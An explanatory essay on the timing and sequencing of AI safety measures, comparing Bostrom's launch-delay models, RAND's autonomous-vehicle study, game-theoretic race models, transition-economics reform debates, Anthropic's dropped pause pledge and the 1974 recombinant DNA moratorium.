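| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
| 20 years | 6% | 813 |
| 40 years | 0.7% | 537 |

Waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would reduce launch risk by two thirds, but people now alive would lose about a tenth of their life expectancy. Someone who cares even moderately about humanity's survival may think this worthwhile. Waiting 40 years would reduce their life expectancy much more, for a smaller further reduction in risk.

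A long delay is also dangerous, because humanity might destroy itself in some other way first. A simple timing model that Binder published in 2021, and that Bostrom cites, compares this background risk with the risk of launching. The model counts only whether humanity survives and launches successfully.

Let h be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The chance of surviving until time t and then launching successfully is e^(−ht) × (1 − p). Waiting helps as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing proportionally faster than h, so the best moment comes when

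kp / (1 − p) = h, or p = h / (h + k)

This threshold is the same as Bostrom's, except that it replaces individual death with extinction and assumes no risk after the launch. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and launch risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity should wait until launch risk is about 1 per cent. If launch risk starts at 50 per cent, the wait is about 38 years, four times as long as in Bostrom's basic model.

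In this model, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, waiting forever is a mistake, but the right delay depends heavily on the size of the background risk. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, humanity should launch after less than 17 years, when launch risk has fallen to about 9 per cent.

Governments may choose to launch advanced AI earlier than would be best for humanity. Suppose the background risk to humanity is 0.1 per cent a year, but one government estimates its own risk of destruction in a nuclear war at 1 per cent a year. That government would launch once the risk of an AI catastrophe fell to about 9 per cent, while humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 per cent.

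Sharing safety research could be dangerous. If a new technique cut launch risk from 15 per cent to 8 per cent, a government might launch immediately. Without the technique, it would have waited about five years and launched at 9 per cent, so sharing the technique still reduces the danger slightly if nothing else changes. But sharing could do harm if other countries would have used those five years to persuade the government to wait longer.

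### When safety comes from use

In all these models, safety improves during the delay. In reality, it sometimes improves mainly because people use the technology, and then a delay can lead to deaths without making anything safer.

RAND, an American research organisation, studied this problem for automated cars in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published in 2017. More than 35,000 people had died on American roads in 2015. The study quotes Mark Rosekind, then head of the country's road safety regulator, asking how many more might die while everyone waited for perfect cars.

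RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* explains that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared 500 scenarios, which varied how the cars were introduced, how widely people adopted them and how they improved. They examined three policies, which differed in how much safer than the average human driver a car had to be before the public could use it:

| Policy | Required improvement on human drivers |
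|---|---|
| Improve10 | 10% |
| Improve75 | 75% |
| Improve90 | 90% |

The permissive policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions over 15 years and in all conditions over 30. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the difference could be thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the worst cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

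Most of that loss must come from delaying later improvements in safety. If cars that were 10 per cent safer had done all the driving in America, they would have saved about 3,500 lives a year, or 105,000 in 30 years. To save several hundred thousand, the cars must become much safer. In the study, this happens sooner if they are already on the road, because their makers can learn from more driving.

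In these scenarios, the strict standard therefore causes deaths at first and never prevents enough later to make up for them. Keeping the cars off the road barely reduces the danger (in Bostrom's terms, k is close to zero), so people should start using them as soon as they are an improvement.

The study's results are forecasts, and they depend on how much the cars learn from driving in traffic. If developers could learn as much from simulations and test tracks, the early launch would lose much of its advantage. Crash records can show how safe the cars have become, but not how safe they would be now if regulators had kept them off the road.

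Even if the forecasts were right, some people would die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided. Those saved would mostly be other people, and nobody could identify them. After a few terrible crashes, public opposition might delay the cars for longer than the strict standard would have.

The same reasoning supports releasing an AI model when its failures are limited and its developer can correct them. Engineers can learn from a car crash because they survive it and can change the next car. The reasoning gives much less support to launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone.

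## Does the order of measures change where we end up?

In the earlier example, a country that scores 50 for how well it handles AI would fall to 40 with domestic limits alone or 45 with a foreign agreement alone, but rise to 80 with both. If it is sure to adopt both, it reaches 80 in either order. But the order may affect whether it ever adopts both. This is an example of path dependence, where later options depend on the order of earlier steps.

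Suppose the country limits its developers first. Foreign governments already benefit from its restraint, so they may see little reason to sign an agreement. If we put the chance that they sign at 0.3, the expected score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52. Now suppose the agreement comes first, and foreign inspectors create pressure for domestic limits. If those limits follow with probability 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 45 = 66.

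These probabilities are invented, and if we swap them, starting with limits scores 64 and starting with the agreement scores 55.5. People who disagree about the order mostly disagree about such probabilities. Someone who thinks foreign governments will negotiate only with a country that has already shown restraint would replace the 0.3 with a much higher number.

The score of 66 also depends on the country getting the agreement. If it has a chance r of getting it and otherwise stays at 50, its expected score is 50 + 16r, which is still above 52 whenever r is more than one in eight.

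Order also affects the depth of the dip, even when both measures are certain to come. Suppose they come five years apart. If the country begins with limits, it spends those years at 40 and loses 50 points in total. If it begins with the agreement, it spends them at 45 and loses only 25. Once both measures are in place, it gains 30 points a year, so it breaks even after six years and eight months in the first case and five years and ten months in the second.

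A government also learns along the way, which is useful if it can still change course. If it could repeal the limits after talks failed, it would return to 50 instead of staying at 40. Starting with limits would then have an expected score of 59, minus whatever the country lost while waiting.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause before they deploy it.

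Bostrom's basic formula assumes that safety improves at a constant rate, but his more elaborate model lets the rate change. In Phase 1, developers can't yet build superintelligence, so safety researchers have to study weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when developers can build it. Researchers can then experiment on the real system, look for failures while slowly raising its abilities, and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

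He divides Phase 2 into four parts. With the rates from one of his scenarios, a launch risk of 50 per cent would fall like this:

| Part of Phase 2 | Length | Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 2d | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Parts 2a and 2b take only 1.3 years, but they reduce the risk as much as nearly 13 years of Phase 1 would at 5 per cent a year.

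Bostrom calculates the best pause for eight scenarios, which differ in the length of Phase 1 and the speed of safety research. He assumes a discount rate of 3 per cent, life twice as good after a successful launch, and some reluctance to gamble. If developers could build superintelligence today and launch risk were 50 per cent, the best pause would be 1.3 years if risk fell at the rates given above, or 4.1 years if it fell by 10 per cent a year in part 2c. No pause in his results is longer than 6.3 years, even when launch risk starts at 99 per cent. Many of the pauses end exactly when Phase 2 moves from one part to the next, because waiting suddenly becomes less useful.

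Those results treat the date when superintelligence becomes possible as fixed. Bostrom then asks what would be best if people could also shorten Phase 1, even to nothing. In the scenario below, Phase 1 would otherwise last ten years, with risk falling 5 per cent a year:

| Launch risk today | Best launch if Phase 1 takes ten years | Best launch if people can shorten Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | In 10.3 years | In 1.3 years |
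| 50% | In 11.3 years | In 1.3 years |
| 80% | In 11.3 years | In 7.2 years |
| 99% | In 11.3 years | In 10.7 years |

In the model, the best plan for a starting risk of 50 per cent is to skip Phase 1 entirely and pause for 1.3 years. Launch risk would then be 26 per cent. After ten years of Phase 1 and the same pause, it would be about 16 per cent. The best plan therefore accepts about ten percentage points more extinction risk in order to launch ten years earlier.

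That trade depends on the model's high death rate, about three times the real one. At the model's rate of 2.5 per cent a year, about 72 per cent of people now alive would survive the early launch and 64 per cent the late one. At the real rate of about 0.8 per cent, the figures are 73 and 77 per cent, so more people would survive the late launch. Bostrom also values reaching a better life sooner, so he might still prefer the early launch, but he couldn't defend it as the way to save the most people.

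More seriously, the pause may no longer be possible when the time comes. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is only a few months ahead, which is enough for a pause of 3.6 months but not for one of 1.3 years.

Suppose launch risk is 50 per cent and a country rushes. Its risk at launch is 26 per cent if it gets its 1.3-year pause, and 50 per cent if rivals are too close for it to pause. If the country instead prolongs Phase 1 by five years, with risk falling 5 per cent a year, its risk at launch is 39 per cent without any pause. Rushing is safer on average than this only if the chance of getting the pause is above 47 per cent. If the slower country gets a pause too, its risk falls to 20 per cent.

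### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, proposes the opposite order, with an immediate pause and a slow resumption only if talks with China fail. Lifland puts the pause before the talks because it gives more time and shows China that the United States is serious. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. No American lead is that long, so an international deal is probably necessary.

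In the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. The group has since changed its mind about the order. *How to pace the US frontier*, which it published in August 2026, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. China might follow the example, and if it doesn't, officials will still have gained experience that helps with a later agreement. The United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

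It also proposes an order for the domestic measures, starting with those that need the least preparation:

1. A temporary pause, which the government could impose almost immediately.
2. Either a rule on computing power, with for example 70 per cent reserved for serving customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies must publish, or a ban on using recently trained models in AI research.
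3. A limit on the risk itself, as judged by outside assessors with access to the companies.

The group thinks a limit on risk would be the best option if governments implemented it well, because companies could go faster whenever they could show it was safe. But it would require competent assessors, and officials could use their discretion to punish a company they disliked. A cap on computing power is cruder but easier to check.

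The group mostly agrees with Bostrom about the value of time. It too thinks a month of delay is worth more late in the process, when researchers have more capable systems to work with. It would still start early, because a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the agreed level when AI has already passed it. Early practice also sets a precedent and teaches officials how to do the job.

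Bostrom fears that an early pause would make later ones harder. If people pause too soon and little comes of it, they may conclude that pausing is pointless and refuse when it would help. The pauses of 2026 haven't had that effect so far, since OpenAI paused again within weeks of its August pause and Anthropic followed in November. But new incidents gave both companies reasons to pause, and a long pause without visible results would be a harder test.

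In August, members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about whether an aggressive slowdown should begin immediately. Some thought it would be clearly good and others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good, partly because they expected fully automated programming to arrive at different times. They all supported trying something more moderate immediately.

### Starting with the means to stop

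Amodei's September plan begins with companies admitting outside evaluators, which each company can do on its own. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says the steps do not have to happen strictly in order.

Evaluators come first because people can't rely on a limit unless someone can check it. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators are also cheap, and a company can dismiss them if the arrangement fails, but it can't recover a lead it has lost.

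Amodei has a theory of how safety practices spread from one company to others. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He isn't impartial about his own company's influence, but the idea of evaluators did spread quickly. Within weeks of his essay, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the leading companies, recommended similar steps for the industry. The United States and China also set up a hotline for AI incidents before the democracies had agreed on any limits, so the steps are already happening in a different order from the one he set out.

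It is much less clear that binding limits will follow. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. A measure with such a small direct effect has to be justified mainly by what it makes possible later. Lifland gives the 14-day waiting period some credit as practice for a longer one.

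Carlsmith would begin by "building the brakes", which means making sure that governments and companies can slow down if they find strong evidence that they must. Suppose a pause costs 10 units and has an even chance of proving necessary. A government that pauses now pays 10. A government that spends 1 unit on the means to stop, and then pauses only if the evidence calls for it, pays 6 on average, a saving of 4. This assumes that the evidence arrives in time and that the government acts on it.

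Carlsmith mentions a reason to pause earlier. AI may make biological attacks easier more quickly than defences improve, so a year of waiting could become more dangerous as AI advances. Bostrom concludes from the same worry that the late pause should be short. If the danger comes from models people can already use, pausing early keeps it from growing but doesn't remove it.

These plans conflict less at the start than later. The AI Futures Project also wants to place auditors inside companies and test the technology for checking agreements, even if nobody enforces a limit yet. A government could begin this work without deciding whether Bostrom or Lifland is right about when to pause.

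### What each side expects of the other

Carlsmith argues that the AI race, often described as a prisoner's dilemma, may be more like a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can catch a hare alone, so each wants to wait only if the other will.

In his example, a country thinks there is a 50 per cent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and a 60 per cent risk if its rival does. If neither races, the risk is 10 per cent. The best choice also depends on how much the country values the futures in which people survive. Suppose it values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40 and a shared one at 70. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

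| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country races | 50 | 33 |

The country does better by racing if its rival races (33 versus 16) and by holding back if its rival holds back (63 versus 50). If its rival values the outcomes the same way, mutual racing and mutual restraint can both last, since neither side gains by changing course alone.

Which outcome happens depends on what each side expects. With these values, the country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 57 per cent likely to do the same. It holds back at 60 per cent and races at 50 per cent, although its values and the risks are the same. This is why Carlsmith warns that treating the other side's betrayal as inevitable can help bring it about.

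The order of moves can change those expectations. Suppose the rival will race unless the country publicly holds back first. By holding back, the country gets 63 if the rival follows and 16 if it doesn't, compared with 33 if both race. Going first is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 36 per cent likely to follow. The move has to be visible and hard to undo quickly, or the rival will reasonably suspect that work is continuing in secret.

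But the game is a stag hunt only for some values. If the country gave a shared world less than about 56 points, it would gain by racing even against a rival that held back, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. A rival with those values would take advantage of a country that went first. Carlsmith also points out that a government which doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless and not want an agreement.

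The risks could also make restraint easier. Suppose that in a race both countries build superintelligence, and humanity survives only if both succeed, with each country's chance of success independent of the other's. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent, and racing against a racing rival is worth about 14 instead of 33. Holding back is worth more, at 16, so the country should hold back whatever its rival does.

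Starting with low stakes may also help. *One Step at a Time* (2020) compares three versions of a repeated game in which players gain by coordinating. The stakes start high, start low and then jump, or start low and rise steadily. In the paper's theoretical model, steady increases work best, because players coordinate at the highest stakes whenever they would have done so in either of the other versions. The version with a jump comes second.

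Two governments could start with low stakes by sharing reports of AI incidents, then admit inspectors to one data centre, and only later limit their largest training runs. Each success would give them some reason to expect the next. The hotline between the United States and China is the kind of measure that could come first. But each step takes time, and AI may become dangerous before the governments reach measures strong enough to matter.

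### Rapid and gradual reform

Economists argued about a similar problem when the communist economies of Eastern Europe were becoming market economies. Some wanted a "big bang", with all the main reforms at once, while others wanted to introduce the reforms step by step.

Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government choosing reforms without knowing how they would turn out or who would gain. They found that gradual packages may be easier to start, and that the best order of reforms creates groups with an interest in further reform.

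One advantage of gradual reform is that a government can stop before it has changed everything. Suppose a full reform has an even chance of gaining 30 units, and the government loses 12 units reversing it if it turns out badly. Making the whole reform at once is then worth 15 − 6 = 9 units on average. If the government tries half the reform first, it finds out whether the rest will work and loses only 4 units if it has to reverse that half. This is worth 15 − 2 = 13 units on average, minus what the country loses while the reform is incomplete. Gradual reform is better if that loss is less than 4 units.

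Taking popular steps first can also build support for later ones. For example, a government might let people open small shops before it closes loss-making factories. The new shopkeepers then have a reason to support laws on property and contracts, and some of the factory workers will have somewhere else to work. If the closures came first, the people they hurt might vote the government out before any shops opened.

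A gradual reform can also become harder to undo. Investors act sooner when they have less to gain from waiting, and Dewatripont and Roland argue in the working-paper version that strong early investment may make the reforms less reversible. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that supporters of a big bang also want permanence and hope to move so fast that what has already happened constrains the next government, whereas gradualists rely on the groups that each stage has won over.

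AI companies might more readily accept a rule that reserves 70 per cent of their computing power for customers than a complete stop, because they could keep earning money. Auditors, insurers and safety researchers who gained work from early rules would have reasons to defend them, but those reasons would be partly selfish and might keep the rules in place after they had stopped being useful.

### When half a reform does harm

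The case for a big bang is strongest when reforms depend on one another. If a government frees prices but leaves every industry a monopoly, for instance, customers may pay more without getting any of the benefits of competition. Dewatripont and Roland (1996), in *Transition as a process of large‐scale institutional change*, treat such interactions between reforms, along with uncertainty and political constraints, as central to choosing how fast to reform.

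Each of the two AI measures also depends on the other. If the chance of getting both as a package is r, and the country otherwise stays at 50, the expected score is 50 + 30r. Trying for the agreement first gave 50 + 16r, so the package is better if the two are equally hard to get. But a package requires two sets of politicians to agree on everything at once. If its chance of success is less than about half the agreement's, trying for the agreement alone is better.

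A partial reform can also block later ones, because it can create a group that wants to stop there as easily as one that wants to continue. Suppose a government frees the market price of oil but still sells it cheaply to state factories. The factory managers can resell the oil at a profit, so they will oppose any later reform that stops them. In AI, large companies might welcome a licensing rule that keeps new competitors out, then use their profits to lobby against limits on themselves.

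Economists disagree about whether institutions must come first. Roland (2001) concludes from the experience of transition that freeing markets, stabilising the currency and privatising may fail without adequate institutions. Zhong (2001), in *Big Bang versus Gradualism*, argues nearly the opposite, that introducing all the reforms quickly and simultaneously is the best policy for efficiency and is also necessary for enforcing property rights. On that view, a government that waits for good courts before it privatises may never get them, because nobody yet owns enough to demand them.

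For AI, Roland's view supports starting with evaluators and inspectors. Zhong's suggests that companies and governments will take inspection seriously only once there are limits to check compliance with. OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting evaluators without any binding limit, which shows that some inspection can come first. But as Mowshowitz complained, the evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised, and they might need a legal limit to get it.

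Going step by step also gives power to whoever chooses the steps. Dewatripont and Roland (1991) show in *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* that a government which controls the agenda can win majority votes for plans that hurt the majority. For example, a government might face three industries with equal numbers of voters. It proposes a plan that takes 2 units each from miners and farmers. If they refuse, it warns, its next plan will take 6 units from one of those two groups and give everyone else a little, but it doesn't say which group will lose. Miners and farmers each face an even chance of losing 6, so both vote for the plan that takes 2. Winning a majority at every step therefore doesn't prove that voters wanted the final outcome.

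### How far the comparison carries

The economic models fit domestic AI rules fairly well because governments don't know how the rules will work, the rules affect one another, and people who lose from them can vote or lobby against them. Starting with measures that are easy to reverse makes sense for the same reasons as in Eastern Europe.

But the models assume that decisions can be reversed, so they apply to the launch of superintelligence as poorly as the case for early automated cars did. Learning by trying is a good reason to experiment with restraints on AI, but not with the AI itself.

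Reformers in Eastern Europe also had working market economies next door to copy. Nobody has seen a society that lives safely with superintelligence, so an early step in AI policy is more likely to lead somewhere its supporters didn't intend. The result of a country's restraint in AI also depends on its rivals, whereas faster reform in Hungary didn't make Polish reform fail. Carlsmith's game is therefore a better guide to the international steps than anything in the reform literature.

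Another difference is that a planned economy mostly stood still or declined while reformers argued, but AI companies gain customers, shareholders and political allies with every month of growth. Later limits will therefore face more opposition. Bostrom's plan for a late pause depends on people agreeing to stop when the most money is at stake. His model assumes that a single decision-maker chooses the date, so it doesn't address how likely people are to agree.

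## How can an interim measure be kept from ending too early or too late?

A government that adopts its measures in the right order still has to keep each one in force long enough to work, and then end it. Ending a measure before things improve leaves people with the loss and none of the gain, while keeping it after it has failed or done its job prolongs the loss for no benefit.

### Why managers cut the work that would help them

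Companies often abandon improvements that would have paid off. Total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects, was fashionable in America in the 1980s, and careful studies found that firms that took it seriously outperformed their competitors. Yet between 1993 and 1999 it fell from third to 14th among the most common business tools. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain such failures with a model based on more than a dozen case studies and built using system dynamics, the modelling method Forrester invented.

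In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, which is how much it produces per hour. Capability rises slowly when people spend time on training, maintenance and better methods, and declines slowly when they don't.

Suppose a team spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on production and 4 on improvement, and makes one unit per hour of production. If it doubles the time for improvement, weekly output drops at once from 36 units to 32, but rises to 40 if better methods later raise hourly output by a quarter. If the team instead stops improvement work, output rises at once to 40, but drops to 32 if hourly output later falls by a fifth because the machines were neglected.

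A manager who has to meet a target this month will be tempted to stop working on improvements. Repenning and Sterman report that improvements take a few months to pay off in a simple process, such as running one machine, and can take several years in product development. Once capability starts to decline, the manager misses more targets and cuts improvement work further. They call this cycle the capability trap.

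Managers also tend to draw the wrong conclusion from early gains. Suppose a manager thinks her staff are lazy and demands more work. Each of them frees six hours a week, two by taking shorter breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training. She sees only the total and concludes that they had been wasting six hours a week, when they had been wasting two. When the machines break down months later, she blames the staff again.

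This mistake is even easier to make with safety measures. A factory that keeps up its maintenance eventually produces more, but nobody can count the accidents that a good safety test prevented. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, attributes the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis to the same neglect of maintenance. If dropping a safety test adds a 5 per cent yearly chance of a serious accident, a company that drops it still has a 77 per cent chance of avoiding one for five years, and its managers will probably decide that the test was a waste of money.

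Voters can put governments under the same pressure. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski considered democracies where economic reform lowers living standards before it raises them. Voters who trust that the recovery will come may choose even a drastic programme, to get the worst over quickly. But as they lose jobs and income, they become less sure of the recovery and turn to politicians who promise relief. Przeworski expected governments to launch programmes, slow or partly reverse them, and then try again with less public trust.

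Poland began a drastic economic reform in January 1990, and its economy was growing again by 1992. But in 1993 voters replaced the reformers with a government led by former communists, which slowed some reforms but kept the market economy. A measure can therefore lose support after the worst is over, because people who remember being better off don't feel they have recovered.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

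Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

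Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

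Anthropic (2026) adds, in its announcement of the new version, that it might be unable to meet the policy's later requirements alone. The policy called for very strong security around the most capable models. RAND had said its highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but they had moved slowly.

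The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments. Some of them conclude that AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

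*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post defending the change in a personal capacity, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions said the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) had already compared such commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and improves as it learns. He suggested critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their rules and whether they settle the open questions.

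This is a reasonable way to develop a filter or a test, but it works badly for a promise to pause. Such a promise is valuable because it holds even when keeping it is difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it ever had to pause. The company's argument about careless rivals may still be correct, but if so, it should have stated that condition prominently when it made the promise.

Even after the change, Anthropic delayed pretraining in November, but no pledge required it to, so nobody could have relied on the delay in advance. Anthropic also issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, so a regulator or rival who relies on a particular clause has to keep checking that it is still there.

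OpenAI also has an escape clause. In 2025 it said that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026). Anthropic has promised to follow some of its own stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. As in Carlsmith's stag hunt, such promises may fail if one company wrongly suspects another of cutting corners.

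### Why some measures never end

Przeworski expected the losers from reform to stop it. In *Winners Take All* (1998), another political scientist, Joel Hellman, found that in many post-communist countries the early winners were the bigger obstacle. Managers who had gained control of privatised factories stripped them of assets. Bankers who profited from unstable money markets opposed efforts to stabilise them, and local officials kept out new competitors to protect monopolies. These winners opposed both a return to communism and further reform.

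Hellman also found that governments more exposed to elections and political competition tended to carry reform further than those insulated from voters. This suggests that the people who profit from an interim measure should not decide when it ends.

Large AI companies could become early winners in Hellman's sense. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, resident evaluators and waiting periods, while a smaller one faces the same costs with far less money. If the rules cost $50 million for each new model, that is 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The large company may oppose the rules at first and later fight to keep them.

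A measure can also last too long without anyone profiting from it. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the risk feels immediate and the benefits distant, so people choose another date. He adds that even if the people in charge change, they may always come from a group that prefers to wait. In his basic formula, a committee whose members were always as healthy as 20-year-olds would never launch, because they would already face the low yearly risk of death that a launch is supposed to bring.

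Bostrom thinks competition would usually keep AI from being postponed forever. If the leading developer pauses alone, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement against AI rather than from officials' practical judgment. A strictly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody can continue development outside it. So the broad membership and strict enforcement that keep a pause from ending too early also make it harder to end.

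### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly about experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. The delay was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and the group proposed an international meeting early the next year.

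That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The participants replaced the pause with graded rules, which required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Scientists doing riskier work, for example, were to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms didn't appear.

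Several features helped this pause end. It covered only some experiments, and the scientists who called for it had stated a condition for ending it and proposed a meeting to review it. They also wanted to do the research themselves, so they had no reason to prolong the wait. The rules that followed were graded, so officials could loosen them a step at a time.

But the same eagerness might have led the scientists to end the moratorium too early if the danger had been real. James Watson, who signed the original appeal, later regretted signing it and thought the alarm had been unjustified. The moratorium is good evidence that people can end a pause once they know more, but weaker evidence that they would continue one against their own interests.

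### What it costs to stop late

The measure from the first worked example loses 2 units a year for three years and then gains 1 a year if it works. If nobody ends it when it fails, the expected result for each later year, with a probability p of success, is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

As before, this is positive only if p is above two thirds. If p is 80 per cent, the expected gain is 0.4 units a year, so it takes 15 years to recover the first 6 units, and the measure breaks even in year 18.

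The measure breaks even much sooner if the government can recognise a failure and stop:

| When the government ends a failed measure | Expected break-even point at 50% | Expected break-even point at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | Year 15 | Midway through year 11 |
| After 5 years | Year 19 | Midway through year 12 |
| After 10 years | Year 29 | Year 14 |
| Never | Never | Year 18 |

If a measure is as likely to fail as to work, each extra year the government takes to end it after it fails delays the break-even point by two years. A reliable way to stop can therefore make even such a measure worth trying.

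Stopping too soon also does harm. If the government gives up after two years, it has lost 4 units and can't gain anything. But once it has good evidence that the measure is failing, past losses are no reason to continue. The government can't recover those losses by adding to them, even if supporters say that people's sacrifices must not be in vain.

### Telling a dip from a failure

Because losses during a dip are no evidence either way, supporters can defend any failure as a dip that is taking longer than expected.

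That defence is much weaker if the measure's supporters said beforehand how long the dip should last. Suppose they give the measure a 50 per cent chance of working and say that, if it works, there is an 80 per cent chance that gains will first appear in year 4 and a 15 per cent chance that they will first appear in year 5. If year 4 passes without gains, the chance that the measure is working falls to 17 per cent. If year 5 does too, it falls to 5 per cent. Supporters who never said how long the dip should last could still claim a 50 per cent chance in year 10.

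The government would do better to learn before year 4 whether the measure is working, which requires a sign that appears early in measures that work and seldom in ones that fail. Suppose a sign appears by the end of year 2 in 80 per cent of measures that work and 20 per cent of those that fail. If a measure starts with a 50 per cent chance of success, that chance rises to 80 per cent if the sign appears and falls to 20 per cent if it doesn't. If the sign appears, the measure is worth continuing over the long run, even if nobody could stop it later. If it doesn't, the government should probably stop the measure.

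Before such a measure begins, its makers should therefore state five things. Suppose a country limits the largest AI training runs for two years while its inspectors learn to find dangerous faults:

| What to state beforehand | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Without the limit, serious AI incidents would probably rise from 10 a year to 20 |
| Depth of the dip | New models arrive up to a year late, and developers lose up to a tenth of their revenue |
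| Length of the dip | Two years |
| Early sign of success | After one year, inspectors find at least six of ten faults that another team has hidden in test systems |
| Conditions for ending | The limit ends when inspectors find nine of ten, if they find fewer than three after a year, or after three years unless parliament renews it |

Testing inspectors on hidden faults gives a good early sign of whether they are learning, because they can't score well just by working long hours or writing many reports. The test also doesn't require waiting for a disaster.

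Anthropic has set a minimum length for its pretraining delay and a review date in January, but it alone will decide whether to extend the delay. If it does, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the work is going badly or Anthropic's standards are high.

### Launching on test results

Most of Bostrom's timing models give a launch date. Another gives developers a rule for deciding whether to launch based on the results of repeated safety tests.

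The model begins when developers first become able to build superintelligence. They think the risk of launching it is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50. Safety work then steadily reduces the risk, whatever its initial level. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developers run a test, and the chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. After each result they revise their estimate and decide whether to launch or wait.

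By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to 64. By the second test, they have done the same amount of safety work in every case, but their estimates differ widely:

| Results so far | Estimated launch risk after the second test |
|---|---|
| Passed both | 13% |
| No tests, for comparison | 32% |
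| Failed both | 56% |

Developers who can't test have to choose one waiting time for all these cases. With testing, they can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that this improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. Under the best policy, developers usually delay briefly and launch within a year or two unless the system was very dangerous to begin with.

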